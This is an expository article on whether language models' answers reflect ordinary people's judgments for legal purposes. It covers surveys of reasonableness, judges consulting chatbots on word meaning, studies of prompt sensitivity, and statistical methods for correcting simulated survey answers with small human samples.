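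Data breaches are a weaker example of models giving a fixed answer that most people don't share. The models mostly answered that the reasonable number per year for a technology company was zero, but the same kind of reconstruction suggests that about 70 percent of people gave that answer too.

The models' answers sometimes varied more than people's. The article reports the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an answer from the median, for 22 of the questions. It was smaller for the models on 13, equal on 4 and larger on 5, so some of the 20 significant differences in spread reflect greater variation in the models' answers.

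Part of the spread in the models' answers comes from pooling 26 models. If one model always answered 30 and another always answered 90, the pooled answers would vary even though neither model's answers did. A court would probably use one model or a few, and the pooled results don't show how much any single model varied. Pooling also gives Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, as much weight as Claude Opus 4.1.

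The researchers' method of removing outliers probably made the models look more uniform on at least one question. They discarded any answer that fell outside the middle half of its group by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. When answers cluster tightly, this rule removes even answers that differ only moderately from the rest. On the number of days for accepting a business contract, 392 of the 520 model answers remained, compared with 236 of about 247 human answers. Some of the missing model answers may have been unreadable, but more than 490 model answers remained on most other questions.

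Patel and colleagues didn't vary the circumstances, so their results can't show whether models turn standards into rules. Their question didn't say whether a pipe had burst or the landlord wanted to repaint. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments that varied both a rule's wording and its purpose. Both reliably affected models' judgments of whether someone had broken the rule, as they did people's, although in one set of scenarios the models gave the wording more weight than the researchers had expected. So a model that answers 24 hours to a question that gives no circumstances might still judge one hour's notice reasonable for a flood.

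### Answers that favor governments and companies

On immigration detention, the typical person allowed 10 days, while the typical model answer was 90. The models' answers also varied far more than people's, so uniformity can't explain this error. Half of the human answers were within 8 days of their median, compared with 60 days for the models.

Removing outliers probably widened the gap a little. It left only 219 of about 247 human answers to this question. Because answers can't be below zero days, the removed ones were probably very long periods, which would have been the closest to the models' answers. Restoring them would still leave the human median far below 90 days.

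Patel and colleagues list seven questions on which the models were more favorable to the government or to companies:

| Question | Median, people | Median, models | Chance that a model's answer is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration detention before removal | 10 days | 90 days | 0.94 |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 0.79 |
| Police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.66 |
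| GPS tracking of a suspect without a warrant | 1 week | 2 weeks | 0.62 |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% | 0.17 |
| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again | 50% | 30% | 0.29 |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months | 0.78 |

(The article's text gives the GPS figures in days, but the survey asked for weeks and the article's table of results uses weeks.)

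Other answers didn't fit this pattern. The models set a lower price than people did for a permit to demonstrate in a city park, allowed a builder less in unexpected costs and tolerated fewer data breaches. The pollution question is also ambiguous. An answer of 30 percent is more favorable to the company than 50 percent if it is a forecast, but stricter if it is the highest risk that a respondent would accept. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the questions to detect this kind of bias. They also didn't ask participants about their politics, so a left-leaning sample might explain some of the gap on policing and immigration.

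The evidence that models are more permissive than people is stronger for the government than for companies. The models were more permissive on four of the five questions about what officials may do or charge.

The models may lean toward existing law and practice rather than toward the powerful. The Immigration and Nationality Act, the main US immigration statute, generally gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final order, which matches the models' median. The 24-hour figure for landlords fits this explanation too. Researchers could test it by asking models and people about places whose statutes set different periods. If only the models' answers changed to match the statutes, those answers would reflect law rather than lay opinion.

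Studies of models as judges provide some support. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in an invented war crimes case that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not.

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 128 real criminal cases. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's actual judgment, a second judgment that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and a third that relied on unsupported legal grounds. The researchers then checked which of the three each model's outcome most resembled. The four commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, came closest to the court's judgment in 84 to 94 percent of cases. In 39 of their 53 misses, the outcome was closest to the rigid application of the statute.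 Three open models erred more often toward unsupported grounds. The study compared models with courts rather than the public, but it suggests that recent commercial models still lean toward the default legal answer even when they have the facts of a case.

### Whose answers the models resembled

Since the models had no personas, Patel and colleagues could also examine whose views the models' default answers most resembled. They rescaled the answers to every question to run from 0 to 1 and treated each set of 25 answers as a direction in 25-dimensional space. They then repeatedly drew random sets of model and human answers and averaged their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree and is 1 when they are identical.

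| Closer group | Other group | Average similarity | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 0.702 and 0.695 | 0.10 |
| Aged 45 or over | Aged 18 to 44 | 0.706 and 0.691 | 0.20 |
| White | Non-white | 0.702 and 0.686 | 0.22 |
| Bachelor's degree or more | Less education | 0.706 and 0.687 | 0.25 |

These differences are small. With a *d* of 0.25, a random set of answers from graduates would be closer to the models' answers than one from non-graduates about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For men and women, the figure is about 53 percent.

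All four differences were statistically significant, but the reported test statistics imply about 10,000 random draws per group. The answers came from only about 247 people, about 64 of them non-white, so another sample might not give the same result.

Patel and colleagues found only three significant differences between human groups on individual questions. Graduates named higher lawyers' fees than non-graduates, and men named higher loan interest rates and permit prices than women. Every family of models was closer to graduates on lawyers' fees, and four of the six were closer to men on interest rates. But the models' answers to both questions tended to be higher than people's in general, so they would have been closer to whichever group gave the higher numbers, even if the models had learned nothing in particular from graduates or men.

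### Do the models track people?

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgments and that no average or median was "wildly divergent" from the human one. Their results on detention contradict this, since the models' median was nine times the human one. On safety spending, the models' median was a third of the human figure.

The conclusion is easier to defend as a claim about rough magnitude. On the other five questions in the table of medians, the medians for people and models were within a factor of two of each other. On six of the 25 questions, including construction delays and loud events near a quiet neighborhood, the models' answers were not significantly higher or lower than people's. Five of those six came from Tobia, whose article printed the questions and mean answers. Memorizing the published answers probably doesn't explain much of the agreement, because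 the models' answer for safety spending was 5 percent, far from the 18 percent that Tobia reported.

A rough magnitude is often too imprecise to resolve a dispute. For example, a former employee might challenge a nine-month ban on working for competitors, which is longer than the typical person's answer of six months but shorter than the typical model's answer of twelve. Even an accurate median wouldn't settle the case. Survey respondents gave a single number, but a jury decides whether particular conduct was acceptable, and a person who names six months as reasonable might still accept nine.

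The human baseline has weaknesses too. About 59 percent of those who gave reasonable amounts had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the share among American adults, and only 7 percent were 65 or older. Some participants may also have used a chatbot, as in other online surveys, although the instructions asked them not to consult outside sources. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes survey respondents using language models for anything from polishing their writing to producing whole answers. Any participant who used one here would have moved the human results toward the models', making the true gap larger than the one Patel and colleagues measured.

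The ban on reasoning made the task more like a quick survey, but a court would have no reason to impose it. The ban may not have worked equally on every model, since some, such as DeepSeek R1, normally reason before they reply. Reasoning could help a model consider how opinions differ, or it could lead the model to recall the relevant statute and follow it more closely. Running the same models with and without reasoning would show which effect is larger. All 26 models date from 2024 or 2025, and Patel and colleagues plan to repeat the survey over time with more models, including the legal research tool Harvey.

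## Tests of what legal words ordinarily mean

American judges usually rely on dictionaries and their own sense of the language to find out what a word means to ordinary people. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, explained in a published opinion why he had also consulted ChatGPT. Lawyers have since argued about whether a chatbot's answer is evidence of ordinary meaning, and researchers have compared chatbots' answers with real people's.

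### Landscaping and physical restraint

James Snell, a contractor, installed an in-ground trampoline and later faced a lawsuit over a child's injury. His insurance covered liability from "landscaping", a word the policy didn't define. A trial court read several dictionary definitions and decided the work wasn't landscaping. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, where Newsom is a judge, upheld the result for a different reason. Snell had said in his insurance application that he didn't build or install recreational equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

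Newsom agreed but wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping." The dictionaries gave him no single test. Requiring natural features would exclude walkways, and requiring a decorative purpose would exclude regrading a yard to keep a basement dry, which Newsom had once done himself and considered landscaping. The trampoline in the photographs didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why and didn't want to decide on instinct.

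One of Newsom's clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer described changing the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes" and gave examples such as trees, paths and fences. This matched Newsom's own impression, but he didn't want to accept it for that reason alone, so he also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was that it could be, and the answer from Google's Bard was more equivocal. Newsom wrote that asking this second question might have been a mistake, and he concluded with a "pretty firm 'maybe'" on whether models could help courts.

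His main reason was that models learn from a huge amount of everyday writing, and courts give most legal words their everyday meaning. He also argued that models cost far less than surveys and that a judge can publish the exact question and answer, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary over another. But he proposed models only as one tool among several.

Newsom returned to the idea a few months later in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon* (2024). Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court followed its own precedent in holding that Deleon had. Dictionaries define "physically" and "restrained" separately, so a judge has to combine the definitions to interpret the phrase. Greenberg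 Traurig's *Sequel Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) reports that Newsom used models to interpret the whole phrase and repeated his view that they should complement the usual tools rather than replace them.

ChatGPT's wording changed slightly when he repeated the question, so he put it to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. He found that the thirty answers shared a "common core", the idea that physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. Pointing a gun from across a counter does not seem to meet that definition, so the models' answers supported a different result from the one precedent required.

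In 2025 Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals used ChatGPT in his dissent in *Ross v. United States*. The majority had overturned Nina Ross's conviction for animal cruelty because prosecutors hadn't proved that more than an hour in her hot car would hurt the dog she left there. Deahl thought it was common knowledge that it would. ChatGPT's answer was an unequivocal yes for a dog in a car at 98 degrees, but "it depends" for a German shepherd outdoors at 25 degrees. Deahl used the contrast to distinguish an older case about a dog left in the cold.

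Deahl was asking about common knowledge rather than the meaning of a word. He wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, but that its answers are some evidence of it, especially when they don't confirm what a judge assumed everyone knew. But a model's answer about dogs and heat can draw on veterinary advice that few people have read, so a confident yes is weak evidence of what the public knows.

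### Thirty answers from one model

Newsom thought the small differences among his thirty answers probably resembled those that a survey of millions of Americans would produce, according to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*.

Newsom gave the models no persona prompts, so each model's answers differed only by chance. This approach still treats each repetition as if it came from a different speaker. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who study how people use legal words, compare such repetition to asking one person the same question repeatedly.

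A model may give the majority view every time, as GPT-4o often did when Jang and colleagues asked it to vary its answers. A model could therefore give the same answer thirty times even if the public is split over whether pointing a gun at a cashier restrains the cashier.

A court can use a model in at least three ways. It can ask for the model's own answer, as Newsom did, ask the model to estimate what share of people would give each answer, or use silicon sampling. Most of the evidence on legal words concerns models' own answers, so it bears on silicon sampling only indirectly.

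### Testing a prenuptial agreement again

Newsom cited *Generative Interpretation* (2024), in which Arbel and David Hoffman, a contracts scholar, argue that models can help courts find the ordinary meaning of a contract, measure its ambiguity and fill its gaps. They often gave a model the whole contract and sometimes other evidence. Bloomberg Tax's *ChatGPT Will Come for Partners' Work in Contract Law, Says Prof* describes a case in which GPT-4 gave one side a 10 percent chance of winning based on the contract alone and a 75 percent chance after it also considered a phone call from the trial evidence. Arbel and Hoffman present models as a tool for judges and a check on their overconfidence, not as a replacement.

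One of their examples is a Florida divorce in which millions of dollars depended on the length of the marriage. Under the prenuptial agreement, the marriage ended when a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later. Arbel and Hoffman asked an OpenAI model which filing counted. The model assigned a probability of 94.72 percent to "second" as the next word of its answer and 0.68 percent to "first".

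In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) repeated the experiment. OpenAI had withdrawn the original model, so they used the replacement the company recommended.

| Model and wording of the answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Original model, "the ___ filing" | "Second" about 139 times as likely as "first" |
| Replacement, "the ___ filing" | "First" more than twice as likely as "second" |
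| Replacement, "the date of the ___ filing" | "Second" five times as likely as "first" |
| Replacement, multiple choice | Almost always option A, whichever filing it named |

The percentages describe how likely a word is at one point in a particular sentence. They don't measure the share of English speakers who would read the agreement that way, and the third row shows that a few extra words in the model's own reply can reverse them. The order of the options affected GPT-4 and GPT-4o less, but swapping the spouses' names, Mark and Jennie, reduced the share of replies without a direct answer from about 80 percent to about 50 percent.

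Newsom's trampoline question was similarly unstable. Grimmelman and colleagues put his two questions to GPT-3.5 and got the answer that installing a trampoline is not typically landscaping. But over a thousand repetitions, his wording produced "yes" twice as often as "no". When they began with "whats landscaping mean?" instead, "no" was six times as common as "yes". The model's definition of landscaping also affected its answer about the trampoline. When the definition ended with "other features", the answer was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it. Asking about the trampoline in a new session would remove that influence, but not the effect of Newsom's wording.

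Another of Arbel and Hoffman's examples is an insurance dispute after Hurricane Katrina over whether "flood" includes man-made disasters. They used embeddings to rank natural and man-made causes of flooding by how close each was in meaning to the insurance clause. The two kinds of cause were mixed together in the ranking, which they took as support for the view that a flood can have a human cause.

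Their calculation required choosing a reference point for measuring the distances and a way to put different models on a common scale. Grimmelman and colleagues tried a reasonable alternative to each. Changing the scale weakened the result, and changing the reference point made the method fail its own check, which used unrelated terms such as "tears of joy". With both changes, the natural and man-made causes no longer appeared mixed. An opposing expert could defend any of these versions, and a judge would have no obvious way to choose between them.

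These reruns mostly used models that are several generations old, so the same reversals may not occur with newer ones. But companies still retire models, so a losing party may be unable to repeat the test that decided its case.

### What would count as a correct answer

Even a stable answer could measure the wrong thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that *Generative Interpretation* produces numbers in four ways. One is the probability of the next word, as in the divorce case. In another example, the model wrote that it was "90%" likely that policyholders would expect coverage for a burglary. That figure is generated text, which the model had only about a 54 percent chance of producing. Elsewhere, Arbel and Hoffman averaged ratings on a 100-point scale, or counted yes and no answers to twenty paraphrases of a question. A court can't assume that 90 percent means the same thing under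 each method, or that under any of them it means 90 percent of people would agree.

Newsom judged the models' answers partly by whether they matched his own impression of the language. This is a weak check, because a judge consults a model when that impression may be unrepresentative. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that a method needs an accepted external benchmark, such as a survey.

Court decisions are another possible benchmark. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the disputed text in eight Ninth Circuit cases was ambiguous, and the model disagreed with the court in four. Random guessing would do as well on average. But eight cases are too few to establish the model's accuracy, since the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate of disagreement runs from about 16 to 84 percent. Judges may also misjudge how ordinary people read a text, so a model could disagree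 with the court and still agree with the public.

Grimmelman and colleagues accept some uses of models in court. They see little harm in a judge asking a model for the best counterarguments to a draft opinion, since the judge can evaluate those arguments without trusting the model. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also favor using models to challenge a judge's reading rather than to settle it.

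### 138 insurance disputes

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, compared models with people on a much larger set of questions. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which about 1,340 native English speakers in the United States read short insurance disputes based on real policies and said whether the policy covered the loss, with "can't decide" as a third option. Each of the 138 disputes received about thirty answers.

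Purushothama and colleagues tested GPT-4 and fourteen open models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and GPT-2 families. Most had little or no post-training, and the largest open models had 70 billion parameters. They chose these models to test Newsom's main argument, that exposure to vast amounts of text teaches a model how people ordinarily use words. They recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply, so random variation between runs couldn't affect the results.

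In one dispute, Steve's car insurance covers his car and any accessories in or on it. An accident damages his GPS navigation system, and he makes a claim. The prompt tells the model to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory" and then asks a question in one of nine formats. Two of them are:

| Format | Question | Answer in Steve's favor |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is Steve covered by the insurance, yes or no? | Yes |
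| Disagreement | Do you disagree with this statement: "Steve is covered by the insurance", yes or no? | No |

A model that understood both questions would answer them with different words but reach the same conclusion. The other formats reversed the order of "yes" and "no", asked whether Steve was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed with a positive or negative statement, asked whether it disagreed with a negative one, or offered two lettered options in either order.

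Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute (15 models, 138 disputes) produced the same conclusion in all nine formats. If every answer had been a coin toss, about eight combinations would have been unanimous.

Some models' answers hardly depended on the facts. In the yes/no format, six of the fifteen models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of those six gave the same answer to all 138. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model always answered "yes." A model that always says "yes" and always picks option A will find for the policyholder in five of the nine formats and against the policyholder in the other four. The Llama model's answers split five to four on 129 disputes, so it was probably following almost exactly this pattern.

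GPT-4 was much more consistent than the headline figure suggests. It reached the same conclusion in all nine formats on only five of the 138 disputes, but in at least seven formats on 125 of them. Much of the inconsistency across all the models came from convoluted questions, such as whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which can confuse people too. Even without the four formats that caused the most trouble, the remaining five agreed only 33 percent of the time. The plain yes/no question accounted for only 3 percent of the answers that went against a model's usual conclusion. A judge would probably ask it that way, but a lawyer who wanted a particular result could try several formats and report only the most helpful one.

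### How closely the models matched people

To compare the models with people, Purushothama and colleagues subtracted the probability of "not covered" from the probability of "covered". The resulting score runs from −1 to 1. If it matched public opinion perfectly, the share of people who thought the policy covered the loss would be

share = 0.5 × score + 0.5

A score of 1 would then mean that everyone said yes, and a score of 0 would mean that people were evenly divided. The researchers fitted a straight line to the actual results and calculated *R*², the fraction of the variation in human answers across disputes that the line explains.

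| Model, in its best format | *R*² | Human majority predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 79% |
| Ministral 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 69% |
| Always answering "covered" | – | 61% |

The remaining models had an *R*² of 0.25 or less. The percentages are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the human answers to choose both the best format and the score at which to switch from "not covered" to "covered". But with a sample of only thirty people, the sample's majority can differ from the public's by chance when the public is nearly evenly divided, so even a perfect model would get some disputes wrong.

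GPT-4's confidence was also a poor guide to how much people agreed. The fitted line implies that when the model was certain the policy covered a loss, a little over 80 percent of people thought so. When it was certain the policy did not cover a loss, about 30 percent of people still thought it did. An insurer could cite that certainty to argue that nobody would read the policy as covering the loss, even though nearly a third of its customers might.

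In one dispute, a home insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", such as a burst pipe. A sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, and the tub cracks and leaks through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of people did. The prompt told the model to consider how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is one. GPT-4 may have based its answer on that phrase without accounting for the fact that paint isn't water. A judge who asks a model about a single disputed word could make the same error more likely.

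Purushothama and colleagues also describe a study by Martínez that compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and lay people on disputes from decided American cases. The model agreed with the lay majority on 78 percent of the items, and on 83 percent of those where the majority was clear. Martínez concludes that models can track the public's view at least as reliably as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't indicate when.

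The two positions are compatible. A tool that is wrong 20 percent of the time could improve on a judge's intuition if the judge is wrong more often. Martínez at least compares the model with courts, which Arbel's experiments on negligence and consent did not. But a model's agreement with the majority does not show how large the minority is, and a court needs to know that when it decides whether a text is ambiguous.

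A follow-up by Petersen and coauthors, which used new human answers, suggests that newer models have solved part of the problem. GPT-5 reached fairly consistent conclusions across formats when it reasoned before replying, but they still matched human judgments only weakly. Greater consistency would make it harder for a lawyer to get a favorable answer by trying different prompts, but it wouldn't make the answer more representative of the public.

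### Predicting hidden contract terms

Critics of *Generative Interpretation* objected that nobody could check its answers, because no record exists of what a disputed text means. In *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman describes an experiment that he and Arbel designed in response. They took three real contracts, hid one negotiated term in each and described a dispute that the term would have resolved. Participants read the rest of the contract and chose among four possible versions of the missing term. The correct answer was the version the parties had written.

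About 465 lay people chose correctly roughly half the time, when guessing would have yielded 25 percent. Law students and practicing lawyers generally did better, and a group of leading models reached 88 percent. The models still scored 68 percent without the contracts, so much of their accuracy came from information about what such contracts usually contain. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favor the other side, the models' accuracy measured against the original terms fell to 60 percent, which suggests that they also used the text they were given.

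In a larger test on 119 commercial contracts from 2025 and 2026, the models scored 87 percent. All six missed the same five contracts, each of which departed from the usual terms in its market. Their agreement would have falsely reassured a court in the cases where the parties had wanted something unusual.

The experiment gives contract interpretation a benchmark other than the understanding of ordinary speakers. Lay readers were right only about half the time, so a model that imitated them well would have been too. Hoffman's models were useful because they outperformed lay people. That is an advantage in a dispute over what two companies agreed. But when the question is what a consumer would understand from an insurance policy, a model that finds a meaning most customers miss could lead a court to hold customers to that meaning.

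### Comparing models with surveys of speakers

Some researchers have asked models to predict how people would understand legal terms, instead of asking the models to interpret the terms themselves. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams had GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate how people would answer questions about statutory terms, and compared the results with Tobia's 2020 survey of 2,800 English speakers. Grimmelman and colleagues report that three of the four methods Engel and McAdams tried gave results significantly different from the survey's. Johannes Kruse has since tried to simulate individual answers instead of totals, which is much closer to the poll of ordinary speakers that Chief Justice Roberts suggested.

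Researchers could use the insurance disputes to compare the three approaches directly. They could ask a current model for its own reading of each policy, for an estimate of how many people would expect coverage, and for the separate answers of a few hundred simulated respondents. They could compare all three with the human answers, preferably on new disputes that the model couldn't have seen in training. If the simulated respondents came no closer to the human split than the model's single estimate did, a court would have little reason to use them.

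## How a small human survey can correct a large simulated one

A regulator who puts the same question to a model and to a few hundred people can estimate the model's error and subtract it from the simulated result. The method works no matter how inaccurate the model is, but so far it has only slightly reduced the number of interviews researchers need.

### Why more simulated answers don't remove bias

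Suppose a label misleads 30 percent of consumers, but only 22 percent of simulated respondents are misled. The error of a simulated sample has two parts:

typical squared error = *b*² + *v*/*N*

Here *b* is the bias, the gap between the model's long-run average and the truth (8 points in this case), *v* is the variance of a single simulated answer, and *N* is the number of answers. Increasing *N* shrinks the variance's contribution to the error but not the bias, so the typical error can never fall below 8 points. It is 9.0 points with 100 simulated answers and 8.0 with 10,000. A random sample of 33 people would do as well as the 10,000 simulated answers.

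The usual margin of error does not include *b*. For 10,000 simulated answers, the margin is plus or minus 0.8 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from 21.2 to 22.8 percent, far from the true share. A survey of 200 people has a margin of plus or minus 6.4 points, but about 95 percent of such surveys would produce an interval that contains the true share.

### Subtracting the model's error

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to combine a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. For an average, the method is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. The regulator has the model predict an answer for each profile in a random sample of the public. The regulator also asks a smaller random sample of real people the same question and has the model predict their answers from their profiles.

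| Symbol | Meaning | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of people asked | 200 |
| *N* | Number of other profiles, with only a prediction | 10,000 |
| *H* | Share of the people asked who were misled | 33% |
| *m* | Share of those same people whom the model predicted to be misled | 24% |
| *M* | Share of the other profiles that the model predicted to be misled | 22% |

By chance, this human sample contains slightly too many misled people. The model's measured error is *m* − *H*, or −9 points. Subtracting it from the simulated share gives

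estimate = *M* − (*m* − *H*) = 22 − (24 − 33) = 31 percent

The bias cancels because it affects both *M* and *m*. As *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, both estimate the model's average over the same population. They are therefore equal on average, leaving only *H*, which is unbiased.

The model still affects the estimate through the difference between *M* and *m*. It predicted that the 200 people would be misled a little more often than the public, which suggests that they were more gullible than average. The correction therefore lowers the human result from 33 to 31 percent.

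If the model is bad at telling who will be misled, this adjustment adds more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved the problem by giving the adjustment a weight, λ:

estimate = *H* + λ(*M* − *m*)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it is the human survey alone. Let *Y* be one person's answer (1 if misled, 0 if not) and *f* the model's prediction for that person. The variance of the estimate is

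Var(*Y* − λ*f*)/*n* + λ²Var(*f*)/*N*

and the weight that makes it smallest is

λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*f*)]

where Cov(*Y*, *f*), the covariance, measures how much answers and predictions vary together. Putting that weight back into the variance gives

variance = [Var(*Y*)/*n*] × [1 − ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*)]

where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for them. The first bracket is the variance of the human survey alone, so the second contains everything the model adds.

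Suppose ρ is 0.5. In a typical sample of 200, 60 people would be misled. The model would identify about 32 of them, miss 28 and wrongly predict that another 12 were misled. The best weight is 0.54, which would turn the invented result above into 31.9 percent. Over many samples, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Average estimate | Margin of error | Equivalent human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
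| 10,000 simulated answers | 22% | ±0.8 | – |
| 200 people | 30% | ±6.4 | 200 |
| Both, with λ = 1 | 30% | ±6.1 | 215 |
| Both, with the best λ | 30% | ±5.5 | 265 |

The 10,000 simulated answers add as much precision as surveying about 65 more people. A million would raise that to only about 67, because the size of the human sample and the correlation between human and simulated answers limit the gain.

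### Why the gain depends on correlation

A model that gave every person a 30 percent chance of being misled would be useless for this purpose, even though its average would be exactly right. *M* and *m* would always be equal, so comparing them could never reveal that the human sample was unusual. By contrast, a model that rated every product two points too high would be wrong every time, but the correction would remove its error completely.

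Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found this difference in the answers of digital twins of more than 2,000 Americans. They ranked 14 kinds of task by how close the twins' answers were to their human counterparts'. Questions on anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on people's estimates, came fourth. But the best weight for those questions averaged only 0.01, because the twins' answers barely predicted which people would give high or low estimates.

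Bunching therefore does harm here even when the average is right. Simulated answers also tend to correlate weakly with those of individual people. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.20 between twins and their human counterparts. At that correlation, adding 10,000 simulated answers would make a survey of 200 people as precise as one of 208. A correlation of 0.7 would make it as precise as one of 385.

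Researchers can get a higher correlation with people's answers by using the model's probability for each profile, or the average of many runs, instead of a single answer drawn at random. If the probabilities are accurate and have a correlation of 0.5 with people's answers, single random answers have a correlation of only 0.25.

### Gains on real surveys

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on a US diet survey and two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. The simulated answers came from four methods, two using prompts and two using fine-tuning on earlier surveys, and each method's results were corrected with 100 human answers. The table shows the range across the four methods, averaged over the three questions. Error is the distance from the full survey's result, as a percentage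 of that result.

| Correction | Average error | Change in effective human sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% to 86% | – |
| Full weight (λ = 1) | 7% to 19% | 32% to 43% smaller |
| Best weight | 3% to 5% | 1% to 7% larger |

Giving the simulated answers full weight made a survey of 100 people only as informative as a survey of 57 to 68 people without them. With the best weight, the largest gain was 14 percent, on the diet survey, where the model had a description of each person's earlier eating habits. Gains also shrank as Krsteski and colleagues raised the number of human answers from 50 to 200.

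Ye and Yoganarasimhan got smaller gains. With the same number of people on every question, the tuned correction reduced the average squared error by 3.6 percent for the digital twins and 1.5 percent for a 2024 election survey simulated with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best weight was zero on 26 of 68 questions for the digital twins and 40 of 133 in the election survey. Gemini predicted voter registration well, but it gave nearly the same answer for everyone on the presidential vote and most of the questions about Gaza. Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest that safety training may discourage models from expressing partisan preferences.

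Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treat human responses as the gold standard and a model's predictions as "potentially informative observations". They tested the method on moral dilemmas, which are closer to legal questions about fault than a diet survey is. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. By the formula for estimating an average, that gain of about 13 percent and the 14 percent gain on the diet survey both correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between the model's predictions and people's answers.

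The same correction works much better where predictions are accurate. When Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated what share of galaxies are spirals, adding software's classifications of telescope images made the estimate far more precise than human labels alone. People's answers are harder to predict, partly because the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. Jessica Hullman (2025) argues in *Validating language models as study participants* that this noise limits what any model could add, and puts the gains so far at no more than about 15 percent. Better models may raise that figure within that limit.

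### Correcting an experiment

The method also works for treatment effects. In the hypothetical experiment on a fruit drink label, a picture of oranges raised the share of misled people by 12 points among human respondents and by 25 points among simulated ones. If researchers also have the model predict the answers of the people in the experiment, they will find that it overstates the effect by about 13 points, and they can subtract the excess. In Arbel's negligence study, the cost of a precaution affected the models' answers too strongly, and the same correction would remove most of that error.

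The human part of the experiment still has to be fairly large. With 100 people seeing each version of the label, the estimated effect of 12 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points, barely small enough to rule out no effect. Model predictions with a correlation of 0.5 with the human answers would reduce the margin to about 10 points.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive several estimators for such experiments, in which only some participants give real answers but the model makes a prediction for all of them. Under stated conditions the estimates are unbiased even in small samples, a stronger guarantee than one that holds only as samples grow. Their software, *mixedsubjects* (2026), also helps researchers divide a budget between interviews and predictions.

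### Who has to be in the human sample

All of these methods depend on who answers the human survey. Design-based supervised learning, a closely related method, requires researchers to know each case's chance of being chosen for a human answer. If they interview people under 25 at twice the normal rate, they give each of those people half the weight when they calculate the model's error. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on 18 text-classification tasks. The method's estimates had little bias, and their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But document labels are easier to predict than opinions, so the test doesn't show how much precision the method would add to a survey.

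If the human sample is skewed, the correction moves the simulated answers toward the views of the overrepresented groups. The study by Patel and colleagues had too many graduates, for example, so a correction based on it would partly reflect what graduates consider reasonable. Participants who secretly use a chatbot would also distort the correction by making the model's error look too small.

A correction that works for the whole public may also fail for a group within it. Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to seven groups in the diet survey. The error fell for six of them but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. A regulator concerned with young consumers would therefore need to measure the model's error among young people. If only 30 of the 200 people in the survey are under 25, an estimate based on their answers alone has a margin of error of about 16 percentage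 points, and adding the model's answers could reduce that margin only modestly.

### What it costs to check a model

The number of people needed to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95 percent confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

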